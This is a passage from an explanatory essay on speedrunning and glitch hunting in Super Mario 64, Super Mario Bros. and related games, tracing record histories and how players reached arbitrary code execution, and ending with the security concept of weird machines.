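The rest of the record is mostly small gains. In the three years to November 2019, runners took 24.5 frames, or about 0.8 seconds, off the original "1 Key" run, according to TASVideos.

Saving a single frame, a thirtieth of a second, took detailed analysis in one part of the 2016 run. On the castle's second floor, Mario has to punch beside a clock without hitting the wall, because hitting it would make him lose his speed. The team had trouble repeating the best punch from earlier runs, so Kehne worked out the geometry of the walls and derived the range of speeds that would work at each angle. The best angle was 1.5 degrees from the wall's perpendicular, instead of the earlier 1.8, and it required a speed between about 394 and 400. In earlier runs, Mario had reached the clock with a speed of 390. Kehne found that if Mario built up less speed at the bottom of the stairs,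 the available ways of slowing down left him with more at the top.

A larger gain came in 2026, when a team of about 75 people finished a tool-assisted run that collects all 120 stars. It takes 1:14:04 on a console, 9 per cent less than the 2012 run's 1:21:23 (TASVideos). Parallel universes account for some of the improvement. In one level Mario no longer rides a slow magic carpet to a house in the sky, so the star there takes 21 seconds instead of 39. Most stars take a second or two less than before.

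Live runners have gained even less. The zero-star record stood at 6:20 on 16 April 2023, in the list that Forward and colleagues took from speedrun.com. FunilaSM64's time in 2011 was 6:41, so runners had gained 21 seconds in twelve years of practice. The 2023 time was Suigi's, and by 17 November 2024 he held the records for 0, 1, 16, 70 and 120 stars. Time Extension reported the reaction in *Mario 64 Speedrunning Declared "Dead"* (2024). In July 2026, Suigi lowered his own 16-star record from 14:35 to 14:32. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario 64 speedrunning sees its "first 16 star world record"* still listed him first in all five categories.

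### The A-button challenge

Some players tried to press the A button as few times as possible, however long the run took. A makes Mario jump, which the designers expected players to do in nearly every part of the game. Avoiding it also rules out the backwards long jump, so players have to find other ways to gain speed and height.

Ukikipedia's *A Button Challenge*, an article on a technical wiki about the game, traces the idea to pages from 2001. An early list by Thiago Trujillo came to about 263 A presses for all 120 stars, but left several stars out of the count. The count was about 212 in August 2013, when a player called pannenkoek2012 began posting videos on the challenge, and it fell to 118 within four months. It has since fallen to 13 on the Japanese Nintendo 64 version and 16 on the others. All these counts assume tool assistance. In real time, players still need 58 presses for 120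 stars, according to Ukikipedia's *Real Time A Button Challenge*.

Players count half a press when a star only requires them to hold A down, since they can carry over an earlier press. The best-known half press was for the star Watch for Rolling Rocks. To get it, Mario built up speed for 12 hours and then travelled through parallel universes. Ukikipedia reports that players eliminated this half press in October 2023. They broke a lift so that it carried bats out of their usual room, and Mario bounced off the bats to reach the ledge.

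Another star took 26 hours. Mario pushed a "bully", one of the game's enemies that shove him, outside the level and ran into it for around 20 hours. The bully gained speed with each collision, until it could knock him across a few hundred parallel universes. Bailey reports in *The most infamous challenge in Mario speedrunning has a new strat* that a player called supermarble94 has since shown how to get the star in 59 seconds, using a pole, some lava waterfalls and a bully stuck in a wall.

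To finish the game without regard to the number of stars, players need to press the A button once on the Nintendo 64 but never on the Wii's Virtual Console, an emulator that Nintendo sold. The difference comes from a platform that bobs up and down in Bowser in the Fire Sea, the level before the second Bowser fight. Each movement involves a small rounding error. On the Nintendo 64 the errors cancel out, but the Virtual Console always rounds towards zero, and because the platform's height is a negative number, it slowly rises. Before anyone had tried it, SaucedButLeaking estimated the wait at around eight days in *Rounding error in Wii VC allows for completion of Super Mario 64*. On 21 May 2024 the streamer Marbler finished a 70-star game without pressing A, in 86 hours and 48 minutes, as reported in Automaton's *Super Mario 64 was just beaten without pressing the A button*. Eight months earlier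 he had needed two presses, according to GamesRadar+'s *For the first time in 28 years, Super Mario 64 has been beaten*.

Nobody trying to finish quickly would have had a reason to look for a platform that rises over several days, or for the 20-hour bully. Pursuing a different goal led people to exploits that speedrunners hadn't found, and a few of the results were useful in speedruns too. The next improvement to the "1 Key" run after 2019 came from an attempt to save a press in Bowser in the Fire Sea (TASVideos). But the challenge's exploits were mostly no deeper than those in speedruns, and involved odd speeds, odd positions and enemies in the wrong rooms.

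### The jump that nobody can repeat

During a race, the player DOTA was climbing through Tick Tock Clock, a level set inside a clock, when Mario suddenly appeared much higher up. A reliable way to repeat this would save time in the level, and someone later offered $1,000 in a video to anyone who could reproduce it. Members of TASVideos argued about it at length.

By then pannenkoek2012 had reproduced the leap by changing one bit of Mario's height at the right moment, which showed what must have happened in memory. The game stores height as a floating-point number, which consists of a sign, a fraction and a power of two. Changing one bit in the power of two can, for example, turn a height of −4,000 into −1,000 and lift Mario by 3,000 units.

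This doesn't explain what changed the bit. A popular guess is that a cosmic ray, a particle from space, struck the console's memory, and Forward and colleagues mention this as the accepted belief. Players who know the code well dismiss the idea. One of them, nim, wrote on TASVideos that it came entirely from YouTube comments.

A member named Ramzi thought the cause was an ordinary glitch and wanted to find it by fuzz testing, feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something unusual happens. nim replied that nothing in the code could produce the leap. If the game adds Mario's upward speed to his height each frame, his height cannot rise by 2,000 in one frame unless his speed is 2,000 or something outside the program interferes. People had spent many hundreds of hours searching the decompiled code for a way to produce the leap, and ruling one out was one of the main reasons for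 decompiling the game.

Ramzi doubted that anybody could hold so much code in their head and be sure. nim also thought a design flaw in the processor was very unlikely, and mentioned that somebody had bought DOTA's console and found nothing wrong with its processor. Ramzi did not blame the processor either, but replied that rare hardware errors can go unnoticed, as when Intel sold the Pentium processor with a fault in how it divided numbers.

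Several physical explanations remain. DOTA reportedly said that his cartridge was sitting crooked, but nim objected that a tilted cartridge produces different, easily recognised effects. nim thought an undiscovered defect in the console was feasible, since another runner's console is prone to similar leaps. nim also found it plausible that an electrical disturbance occurred while the console was reading Mario's animation data from the cartridge, and remembered hearing a noise in DOTA's house on the recording at about that moment. The cause is still unknown, but the code gives players a good reason to stop looking for a button sequence, whereas failed attempts alone could not have shown that none exists.

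### No known code execution

In the same discussion, nim called code execution "almost definitely not possible" outside the Virtual Console version. This is one experienced code reader's judgement. One of nim's supporting claims, that the game has no code that could update an arbitrary place in memory, may be too strong, because another member had earlier quoted a programmer who found something close to such code. If the number for the sound setting is too large, pressing the sound option on the file-selection screen makes the game write outside the intended area. The programmer thought this could disable part of the title screen's code, but gave up trying to exploit it. The setting has only a few legal values, so a player would first have to corrupt it by some other means, and nobody has published a way to do that.

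Players have achieved code execution in other games on the same console, in *Pokémon Stadium* with glitched data from a second game and later in *Ocarina of Time* (TASVideos), so the console doesn't prevent it. *Super Mario 64* also has its own version of the error behind stale reference manipulation. If Mario grabs a bomb on the frame it explodes, he keeps holding its place in memory after the bomb is gone, and then holds whatever loads into that place next. Players call this cloning, and the 2026 run uses it to bring a star into Mario's hands. Cloning belongs at step 4 because the game writes the position of Mario's hands into the record of an object he never picked up.

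The same mistake leads to code execution in *Ocarina of Time* and a misplaced star in *Super Mario 64* because the programmers arranged memory differently. In *Ocarina of Time*, the game's code could fill the freed memory, and Link's angle could then overwrite an instruction. In *Super Mario 64*, the freed memory is one of a fixed set of object slots, so only another object's data can fill it.

Players have not achieved code execution in Super Mario 64, despite thirty years of play, a complete decompilation and the use of trigonometry to save single frames. It may still be possible, perhaps using the sound setting, but the failure to find it so far counts against the view that enough searching will lead to code execution in any game. Players did get through a door that experts had called impossible, but they did it by manipulating Mario's speed and position, as they were already doing in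 2007.

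## Super Mario Bros.: a record near its floor, and code execution found after 40 years

Players reached code execution in the original *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) forty years after the game came out. By then, its speedrun record had fallen by only about six seconds in nineteen years.

The game has eight worlds of four levels each, numbered 1-1 to 8-4. Nintendo hid warp zones in 1-2 and 4-2, with pipes that lead to later worlds. A runner who uses them plays only eight of the 32 levels. The run ends when Mario touches the axe behind Bowser in 8-4. Because the warps already skip so much, glitches can save little time. The American runner Niftski holds both the record with glitches, 4:54.299, and the record without them, 5:02.685, which is 8.4 seconds slower.

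### The any% record since 2007

The last column of the table shows how many frames slower each record was than 4:54.265, the best tool-assisted time under the rules for live players.

| Date | Time | Runner | What was new | Frames above 4:54.265 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 5:00.355 | andrewg | Wrong warp in 4-2, wall jump in 8-4 | 366 |
| July 2013 | 4:58.159 | andrewg | Faster wrong warp | 234 |
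| June 2014 | 4:57.693 | Blubbler | Bullet Bill glitch in 8-2 | 206 |
| October 2016 | 4:57.194 | Kosmic | Flagpole glitch in 1-1 and 4-1 | 176 |
| October 2017 | 4:56.528 | darbian | Flagpole glitch in 8-3 | 136 |
| September 2018 | 4:55.913 | Kosmic | Passing through a pipe in 1-2 | 99 |
| November 2020 | 4:55.430 | Niftski | Faster Bullet Bill glitch | 70 |
| April 2021 | 4:54.948 | Niftski | Flagpole glitch in 8-1 | 41 |
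| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | Niftski | "Lightning 4-2" | 22 |
| January 2025 | 4:54.565 | Niftski | Cleaner play in 8-4 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 4:54.415 | averge11 | Cleaner play in 8-4 | 9 |
| June 2026 | 4:54.365 | LeKukie | Cleaner play in 8-4 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | Niftski | Cleaner play in 8-4 | 2 |

None of these tricks is deeper than step 3 on the depth scale. The wrong warp, at step 3, was already in the 2007 run, and most of the later tricks get Mario partly inside a wall, a pipe or the block under a flagpole.

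Maru370 made the 4:54.265 run in 2019, beating the previous best by one frame. According to Kotaku Australia, such a run may do only what a person could in theory do on an NES controller. That excludes pressing left and right at the same time, which makes Mario accelerate faster. HappyLee's tool-assisted run from January 2011 uses that trick and is 14 frames faster when timed the same way. In April 2026, TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario Bros* still listed it as the current run using warps, with a separate entry for the European version.

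Nobody has proved that 4:54.265 is the minimum, but tool-assisted runs, which allow perfect control of the buttons, have barely become faster in fifteen years. In an April 2021 article carried by eugames, Niftski argued that live runners were unlikely to reach 4:53 soon because no new tool-assisted time-savers had been found since December 2010.

### The 21-frame rule

Records in this game tend to fall in jumps of about a third of a second because, as Kotaku explains, the program checks whether a level is over only once every 21 frames. A player who just misses a check waits up to 20 frames for the next one. Runners compare the system to a bus that leaves every 21 frames.

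Suppose the game makes checks on frames 2,100 and 2,121 of a run. A runner who finishes a level on frame 2,120 waits one frame for the next level to begin. If she finishes 19 frames earlier, on frame 2,101, she waits 20 frames and gains nothing. If she improves by one more frame, she catches the earlier check and the next level begins 21 frames sooner.

The same small trick can therefore save 21 frames in one level and none in another. The rule also makes the game more predictable. Enemy behaviour depends on a sequence of random-looking numbers that advances every frame, so a runner who catches the same checks as an earlier run sees enemies behave the same way. Runners wait on the title screen for a set time before starting so that a cannon in 8-2 will fire as early as possible.

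The exception is 8-4, the last level. As Set Side B's *What and Why Are Super Mario Bros. Frame Rules?* points out, no level loads after it. The clock stops when Mario touches the axe, so every frame counts.

### Tricks that only tools could do

The wrong warp in 4-2 saves about five seconds. The game stores one value for where the next pipe or vine leads, and updates it as the screen scrolls. In 4-2, a hidden vine leads to the warp zone and a pipe further on leads to a bonus room. If Mario is 20 pixels further right on the screen than usual, he reaches the pipe before the screen has scrolled far enough to change the value. The pipe then takes him to the warp zone, so he doesn't have to climb the vine.

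The runner moves Mario those 20 pixels by making him bump into objects while travelling backwards, which pushes him forward on the screen. Andrew Gardikis, known as Andrewg, used three bumps in 2007. By 2013 he was using two, which was quick enough to catch an earlier check but very hard to do. In 2016 the runner darbian estimated that he succeeded about 3 per cent of the time.

For years, only tool-assisted runs could use the flagpole glitch. When Mario touches the flagpole at the end of a level, the game normally lowers the flag before he walks into the castle. If he touches it while he is partly inside the block at its base, the game skips lowering the flag. This requires positioning him to within a fraction of a pixel, and players thought nobody could do it live. The glitch hunter sockfolder, one of the two discoverers of Ganondoor, wrote a program that tried Mario's possible movements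 by brute force. It led him to a sequence a person could repeat, and a video of the method appeared in September 2016. Kosmic used it to break the record the following month.

"Lightning 4-2" took longer to develop. In 2018, HappyLee worked out that the wrong warp could reach an even earlier check if Mario clipped into a wall and jumped out on the right frame. Kotaku reported that the clip saves only three frames and that a runner called Tole had done it by hand. KingOfJonnyBoy then found a version for live runs that replaced the clip with a bump into a coin block and a wall jump. Niftski first tried it in a run in 2021 and set a record with it on 6 September 2023.

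That run was 0.167 seconds faster than his previous record, which had stood for 395 days, according to GamesRadar+'s *There's a new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record*. This is only 10 frames, so he must have lost 11 of the 21 he had gained, and he can only have lost them in 8-4, the last level. He had now caught every check that the best tool-assisted run caught, and the 22 frames still separating the two runs were all in that level.

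It took him 490 days to save the next four, GamesRadar+ reported. The record has fallen eight times since September 2023, by between two and four frames each time. Some of the effort was for a prize of $5,000 and a Mario-themed table, which a woodworking company had promised to whoever held the record on 1 January 2026. Equipment mattered too. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)* lists LeKukie's six-frame gap. LeKukie had played on a Brazilian console that runs slightly slow until other runners donated better equipment. Niftski and averge11 switched between a keyboard and an NES controller during their runs. The community voted to ban this in early 2026 and allowed it again in July.

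Niftski set the current record on 31 October 2026. *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026) reports that he was streaming for Halloween, dressed as Mario, and had promised to talk like him for the whole stream. He had just said he hoped not to get the record that day.

### A crash in *The Lost Levels*

Code execution came from the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*, which most English speakers know as *The Lost Levels* and which builds on the first game's program. Luigi's Sidekick, a casual player using a Nintendo Switch, posted the clip of the firebar crash on 13 March 2025. The game crashed as Mario fell into lava in level 8-4 while touching a wall. Speedrunners noticed the clip later that month. Within days they had reproduced the crash and used it to reach the ending, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* (2025).

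The crash involves the slots where the game stores enemies. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, needs two slots. If only one is free, the game searches for another, runs past the end of the list and writes to the first memory cell that contains 0. The first firebar fills an unused cell. If the player makes another appear, the game continues to the cell that holds a green Koopa's type number, which is 0, and changes it to 132. No enemy has that number, so when the game looks up the code for it, it gets an address right beside the cells that store the controller's button presses.

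Simplistic6502, who knows the console's processor well, confirmed that players could run code this way. The programmer threecreepio worked out a payload, and web2000 made the first complete run. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues, 2026) then saved nine frames and finished in 7:44.668, 19.25 seconds faster than the game's best tool-assisted run without code execution. The gain is small for such a deep exploit because the glitch works only in the last level.

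### Minus World and a year of dead ends

Afterwards, threecreepio checked whether the original game had the same weakness, although he was sure it didn't. He chose the Famicom Disk System version because certain signals that interrupt the processor crash the attempt on a cartridge but not on the disk version. The disk version also has a more useful Minus World.

Minus World is one of the oldest famous glitches in gaming. Near the end of 1-2, Mario can slip through a brick wall and enter a pipe before the game has set where it leads, which takes him to a level labelled "World -1". Glitch City's *Super Mario Bros* explains that this is really World 36-1, with the number 36 drawn as a blank. On the cartridge, it is an underwater level that repeats endlessly. Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025) describes how the glitch encouraged players to look for other hidden worlds.

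On the disk version, the same pipe leads to three different levels, which a player can finish. Doing so counts as winning the game and unlocks the second quest, a harder version in which the player can choose the starting world. HappyLee won this way in 2:44.61 in 2009, a little over half the time of his run through the ordinary warps. TASVideos lists the run separately as a "-3 stage ending".

In the first of these levels, the game reads part of its own program as the list of enemies, which happens to include many Bowsers. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Bowser needs two slots, just as the long firebar does in the sequel, so threecreepio thought he only had to get the right enemies on screen together. He tried from April to October 2025 without success. Much of the enemy code does not run underwater, so Mario cannot stomp on enemies, and they do not turn round when they collide. The Koopas appeared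 in the wrong places, and the later Bowsers were too far away to reach in time. He and andrewg had also discussed the "vine glitch", which makes the game read its enemy list from a different starting point, but it produced nothing useful in Minus World.

On Christmas Day, threecreepio set up a group chat with Kosmic, Simplistic6502 and a player called Lain. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* credits Kosmic with assembling the team, but threecreepio says he approached the others himself after months of work.

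The group kept discussing why the glitch could not work. Kosmic and threecreepio agreed that it would work if the level's only Goomba could walk to the right. Threecreepio then realized that Buzzy Beetles replace every Goomba in the second quest, and that they turn to face the player when they land. The beetle in this level starts high above the ground, so if Mario waits on the right side of the screen, it drops, turns and walks towards Bowser, taking the last slot at the right moment.

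### Instructions from the graphics chip

The slot glitch was still supposed to change a green Koopa, but there was no Koopa. Two unused memory cells also had to be filled first, and only two Bowsers were within reach. Loading a Bowser turned out to write to an extra cell, so the first Bowser filled both. The second then wrote to the next cell that contained 0, which records whether the player's character is on the ground, jumping or climbing.

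That number is normally between 0 and 3, and the game uses it to choose from a list of four addresses. Each address takes up two bytes, so the game doubles the number to find its place in the list. Loading Bowser into the last slot changes the number to 132. Doubling gives 264, which is too large for a byte and wraps round to 8, the position just past the end of the list. The two bytes there form the address 2060.

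Address 2060 belongs to the graphics chip. The processor communicates with this chip through eight cells called registers, which repeat throughout the addresses from 2000 to 3FFF. The values it reads from them depend on what the chip is drawing at that instant. The processor was now taking its instructions from these registers, which threecreepio thought would be close to impossible to test, let alone control.

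OnehundredthCoin had just spent a long time studying one of those registers for a set of emulator tests. He heard Kosmic say on a stream that code execution in the game was very close but impossible, and wrote to ask for details. He found that when the processor reaches address 2064, the chip is going through its list of objects to draw. About half the time, it returns the vertical position of the last object, here a Blooper, the game's squid. The next two registers can't be read properly, so they return the same byte again. The processor therefore gets three identical bytes, and the player chooses their value by controlling how high the Blooper swims.

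OnehundredthCoin tried all 256 values and found about 20 that write to memory. Since the disk version keeps its program in writable memory, some of these could change the program. Threecreepio checked each one against a disassembly. The most promising broke the routine that scrolls the screen and sent the processor into working memory, but execution always crashed or turned back 20 bytes before reaching the controller data.

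Simplistic6502 then pointed out that they could play as Luigi. If the Blooper's height is 9C in hexadecimal, the processor runs 9C 9C 9C, an undocumented instruction. It combines a number from one of the processor's registers with one more than the first half of the address, giving a result that has a 1 bit only where both numbers do.

| | Hexadecimal | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the processor's register | 0A | 00001010 |
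| First half of the address, plus one | 9D | 10011101 |
| Result | 08 | 00001000 |

The processor writes the result, 08, to address 9C9C plus the current player's number. Mario's number is 0 and Luigi's is 1, so with Luigi the 08 goes to 9C9D instead. That address is in the routine that controls mushrooms and other power-ups, where the game checks which kind it is handling.

As an instruction, 08 pushes one extra byte onto the stack. The next time the routine ends, the processor uses that byte as half of its return address and jumps to 0F34. The NES can reach its working memory through four sets of addresses, and 0F34 refers to a byte 22 bytes before the ones that store the controllers' button presses. Fifteen minutes after first testing this change, threecreepio had code execution he could control.

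### Twelve instructions to the ending

The player now resets the console, which leaves the altered program in place, and starts again in 3-1. The choice of level matters because the processor has to get through those 22 bytes without freezing. One of them stores the type of scenery, and the value for mountains freezes the processor, so 1-1, 4-1 and 6-1 cannot be used. In 8-1, the only power-up is halfway through the level.

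In 3-1, Mario stomps on a flying Koopa and kicks its shell into another, which frees an enemy slot and puts a safe value in one of the cells. He must also stand at an exact position with the screen scrolled to an exact point, so that two more cells contain the instructions that return the processor to the game. Once a mushroom finishes rising out of its block, the processor runs the button inputs from the two controllers as code, one instruction per frame.

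Simplistic6502's payload has twelve instructions. Most of them prepare addresses, and the last few change two numbers that the game needs for its ending. The game counts worlds from 0, so it stores World 3 as 2. The payload adds one to make 3, doubles that to 6 and adds one again to make 7, which is World 8. It also doubles the game's mode number from 1 (ordinary play) to 2 (the end of a castle). The game then displays the victory message. HappyLee, who learned the processor's instructions for the project, saved two frames by using the positions of Mario and the shell as the two halves of an address.

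Threecreepio also adapted his tools from *The Lost Levels* to take full control of *Super Mario Bros.* The tools build a small program one bit per frame while Mario is still moving, and that program then reads larger programs from the controller. A player could load any level, or a different game.

The exploit relies partly on old discoveries. Players had known about Minus World since the 1980s, and HappyLee had shown in 2009 how quickly they could finish it on the disk version. But a casual player found the slot glitch by accident in another game, and the rest required a disassembly, recent work on accurate emulators and people who could read machine code. Runners had not found the exploit in decades of trying to finish faster, and probably never would have, because this route is slower than the one they were improving. Even so, people found code execution in a game whose speed record had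 almost stopped improving. On TASVideos, a member called Patashu listed "SMB1 is too well studied to have ACE hiding in it" among the falsehoods that speedrunners believe.

### Unreliable consoles and a second cartridge

The exploit does not always work, even on the right version. The processor and the graphics chip keep time separately, and they start in one of four alignments each time the console powers on. In one of these, the processor reads the wrong value from the Blooper's register. Other timing differences add to the uncertainty, and Kosmic's console behaved differently from every one that OnehundredthCoin owned. On consoles with earlier versions of the graphics chip, the processor can't read that register at all. The team got the run to work on real hardware at least three times.

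The run is also slower than HappyLee's 4:57.31, which uses the ordinary warps, because it has to finish Minus World, return as Luigi and start a new game. Kosmic stressed that solving the problem mattered more than its use in speedruns, and Kotaku expects even a faster version to get its own category. The inputs are too precise for anyone to perform live.

TASVideos accepted threecreepio's run in its Alternative class. One member, LarmaRatPatter, admired the work but wasn't convinced it belonged on the site. It was neither the fastest run nor the first to execute code in *Super Mario Bros.* HappyLee replied that the earlier code execution depended on swapping cartridges, which speedruns and tool-assisted runs normally forbid.

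OnehundredthCoin had made that earlier run, which TASVideos published in June 2024. It begins in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, where a tool-assisted player can take full control in less than a second. He used this control to fill the console's memory with chosen values, then swapped in the *Super Mario Bros.* cartridge. That game clears almost all of its memory when it starts, but if the stored high score looks valid, it keeps the score and the last world the player reached. His values pass this check, so Mario starts in World N, which is world 23 and lies outside the game's normal eight worlds.

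From there, according to TASVideos, the game reads past the end of three tables in a row. When Mario kills Bowser with fireballs, Bowser turns into a different enemy depending on the world, such as a Goomba in World 1. The table of these enemies has only eight entries, so in World N the game reads past its end and gets object 201. It then looks up the code for object 201, which doesn't exist, and lands in the routine for changing screens. That routine raises the number for the game's current activity from 3 to 4, which is past the end of the third table. The processor ends up at address 53AE, where there is no memory.

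As in the Chuck glitch in *Super Mario World*, the processor runs whatever byte was last on the wires. If the player is holding A, it soon reaches a part of working memory that the game never clears, where the program from *Super Mario Bros. 3* is still stored. The run lasts 4:52.65, but that leaves out the part in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, and about three and a half minutes of it is a music video sent in through the controller. Without a second cartridge, nobody is known to have run their own code in the cartridge version of *Super Mario Bros.*

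## What the five games have in common and where they differ

Players have run their own code in four of the five games. The table gives the earliest date by which they had an exploit at each step of the depth scale. "Undated" means players have such exploits, but the date of the first is unclear.

| Game | Released | Steps 2 and 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Is the deepest exploit also the fastest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
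| *Super Mario Bros.* | 1985 | 1980s (Minus World) | Undated (cartridge swap) | 2024 with a second cartridge, 2026 without | No |
| *Super Mario World* | 1990 | Undated | By 2011 (null sprite) | 2011 | Yes |
| *Super Mario 64* | 1996 | By 2007 (no stars) | Undated (cloning) | None known | No |
| *Pokémon Red*, *Blue* and *Yellow* | 1998 | Undated | By 1999 (MissingNo.) | 2012 | Not in *Yellow* |
| *Ocarina of Time* | 1998 | By 2006 (Five Bosses) | 2007 (Reverse Bottle Adventure) | 2019 | Yes, by runners' own definition |

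Players reached the steps in different orders and at different ages of each game, so years of searching alone don't explain how deep the glitches went. *Pokémon* players started at step 4 by accident and took another thirteen years to reach step 5. In *Super Mario 64*, most finds have stayed at steps 2 and 3. *Ocarina of Time* players reached the steps in order, but in 2012, five years after Reverse Bottle Adventure, its runners went back to shallower wrong warps.

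The five games came out over thirteen years, yet nobody seems to have run arbitrary code in any of them before 2011, when *Super Mario World* was 21 years old and *Pokémon* was 13. How long each community had been searching probably mattered less than something that reached several communities at about the same time, most likely better tools and the example of the first successes. Four games make a small sample, though, and the fifth, *Super Mario Bros.*, took more than another decade.

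Players also saw deep glitches long before they could use them, as with MissingNo. and the carried objects in *Ocarina of Time*. *SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (Challenger, 2026) describes another case, in the Super Nintendo version of *Prince of Persia*. If the player chooses "Game End" from the pause menu, the game runs one more frame before it quits. If the Prince is just about to change rooms, the game loads the next room during that frame, while it is already shutting down. It draws loose rubble from out-of-date addresses, which appears as a cloud of garbage. If the Prince is standing in the cloud, the game overwrites data such as his health or the current level.

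In 2014 a player called mintlody posted a short tool-assisted run that did this three times and jumped from the first level to the twentieth and last. Research began only in 2018, when another player tried to repeat the run and failed at the third corruption. Challenger submitted a complete run on 1 October 2026, more than twelve years after the first video.

### What changed the search

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a simple recording tool ended a years-long search for a way past a magical barrier. The barrier blocks a bridge to the final area, which Link reaches early in the game. It is extremely tall, and if Link gets into the space behind it, the game knocks him back out. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reports that none of the players' theories had worked in about five years of trying, and that a bounty of at least $800 awaited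 anyone who succeeded.

In 2016 the player Girtana1 posted a video of Link on the far side. The video didn't show how he got there, and others were so sceptical that he took it down. That August, LinkOscuro got through in the game's HD remaster using Item Sliding, a new glitch that gives Link enormous speed. Nobody knew how to repeat the trick reliably, and because it required an item from late in the game, it would probably save about five minutes instead of the hour that people had imagined.

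In 2017 Girtana1 got through the barrier again while running a program that recorded his controller inputs. Within about a day, runners had used the recording to work out a fairly consistent method, which they call Barrier Skip. Link lines up with a nearby wall and slides into the barrier (Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*).

Players of the GameCube original turned to a deeper glitch in 2019 because Item Sliding doesn't exist in that version. The glitch gives Link endless arrows. According to Kotaku Australia, if he fires enough of them inside Hyrule Castle, the game removes other objects to free memory. The arrows remain when he goes outside, the barrier is missing, and he can walk across the bridge. This interferes with memory more deeply than a fast slide does, but it falls a little short of step 4 because the game never writes a value to the wrong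 place.

Saved states let a player return to the same moment as often as necessary. Challenger's submission lists 62,095 rerecords, or returns to an earlier state to try again. Saved states also allow systematic searches. In his joint submission with threecreepio, OnehundredthCoin describes how he usually tests an instruction. He saves just before it runs, forces it to one of 256 values, records the result, then reloads and tries the next value. His emulator could not run disk games, so for *Super Mario Bros.* he copied the memory contents from another emulator and ran the loop on those.

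Disassembly and decompilation let players find a weakness before they can reach it in play. Players of *Tetris* on the NES studied the decompiled program in 2021 and began discussing the basic method for using a crash to run their own code. In December 2023 a player got far enough to crash the game, after 40 minutes and 1,511 lines. By May 2024, players were using that crash to run code on unmodified consoles, as Ars Technica's *Hackers discover how to reprogram NES Tetris from within the game* (2024) reported. They enter their code as names in the high-score table, which accepts only letters, numbers and a few symbols. According to TechSpot, one such program changes the score calculation so that the game stops crashing for a while.

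icode4.coffee's *Tony Hawk's Pro Strcpy* gives a rough measure of how much readable code helps. In 2016 its author was looking for ways to run code on Microsoft's Xbox through the *Tony Hawk* skateboarding games. He typed an odd piece of text from one game into a search engine and found the leaked source code of another in the series. He reckoned that this cut the search for the functions he needed from a few days to a few hours. He had already found the exploit itself by deliberately causing a crash. In *Tony Hawk's Pro Skater 4*, players can build a skate park and name its jumps, using up to 31 characters. He put a long row of capital As in a saved game instead. The game crashed with its program counter at 41414141, and 41 is the hexadecimal code for A, so his text had overwritten a return address.

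Speedrunners have also learned to treat accidental crashes as leads. Luigi's Sidekick posted a clip of *The Lost Levels* crashing, and nineteen days later alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025) submitted a complete code-execution run, *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818*, listing Luigi's Sidekick as an additional author. The method then spread to *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a 1986 version made to promote a radio programme. Its last level comes almost unchanged from *The Lost Levels*, and two players started work on that version as soon as they heard the news, according to TASVideos.

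People also carried methods between less similar games. Cecil and colleagues credit Masterjun, who had made the first published code-execution run of *Super Mario World*, with adapting McIntyre's *Pokémon Yellow* exploit to *Pokémon Red*.

More accurate emulators mainly helped players tell real exploits from false ones. OnehundredthCoin's first attempt to run code in *Super Mario Bros.* from a second cartridge worked in an emulator but failed on a console, because the emulator handled open bus incorrectly. He marked the run as cancelled (TASVideos). About a year later, after the emulator was corrected, he had a larger program that worked on real hardware. But when he fixed a graphics-chip error in the same emulator for the 2026 run, he believed the fix was critical and later found that the run worked without it.

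### Why exploits compound

In computer security terms, players who exploit a corrupted game are programming a "weird machine." *What are Weird Machines?*, a Dartmouth page by the computer scientist Sergey Bratus, traces the phrase to a 2009 talk that described exploitation as finding a machine hidden inside a program and programming it with carefully chosen inputs.

The security researcher Thomas Dullien defined the idea precisely in his 2017 paper *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts from the machine the programmer had in mind, with its planned states and the moves between them. The real program only imitates that machine. Some of the processor's possible states match a planned state, and others occur briefly on the way from one planned state to the next. Dullien calls all the rest weird states. A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running,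 but its ordinary operations now act on data they were never meant for. The result is a weird machine, in which each input selects an operation, so the inputs together form a program.

In *Pokémon Red*, those operations are menu commands. Throwing an item away subtracts one from the second byte of a two-byte pair. Swapping two Pokémon can shift data by an odd number of bytes, so a byte that was an item's number becomes a quantity, which the player can then lower. Cecil and colleagues used this method to turn part of the rival's name into an instruction.

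| Byte at the start | "Items" thrown away | Byte at the end | What it means to the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225, a symbol in the rival's name | 20 | 205 | Run the routine at the following address |
| 80, the marker that ends the name | 24 | 56 | Second half of the address |
| 0, an empty cell | 45 | 211 (counting down past 0 wraps round to 255) | First half of the address |

The designers built the subtraction into the game, and it works as intended. Subtraction alone lets a player alter only half the bytes, and shifting alone only rearranges the existing ones, but a player who can do both can write instructions. Exploits therefore build on each other, because a new glitch adds an operation or gives existing operations more memory to work on. A glitch that looked useless for years may have needed only one other glitch to become useful.

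What a single error makes possible depends heavily on how the programmers arranged memory. Dullien demonstrates this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each paired with a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns its secret and deletes the pair. He wrote two versions of the server and imagined an attacker who could flip one bit of memory, outside the processor's registers, at any moment.

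In one version, each record has three cells: a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attacker stores a few records so that one lies just before the victim's, and flips a bit so that an address points one cell too far. The server now reads the attacker's record one cell off, treating his secret as the password and the victim's password as the address of the next record. When the attacker sends his own secret as a password, the server accepts it and deletes the "record", overwriting the victim's password with the location of some free space. The attacker knows that location, so he sends it as a password and receives the victim's secret.

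The other version keeps the pairs in a plain row of cells and searches the whole row each time. It contains no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that an attacker gains practically nothing by flipping a bit there, because the attacker could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra ordinary requests.

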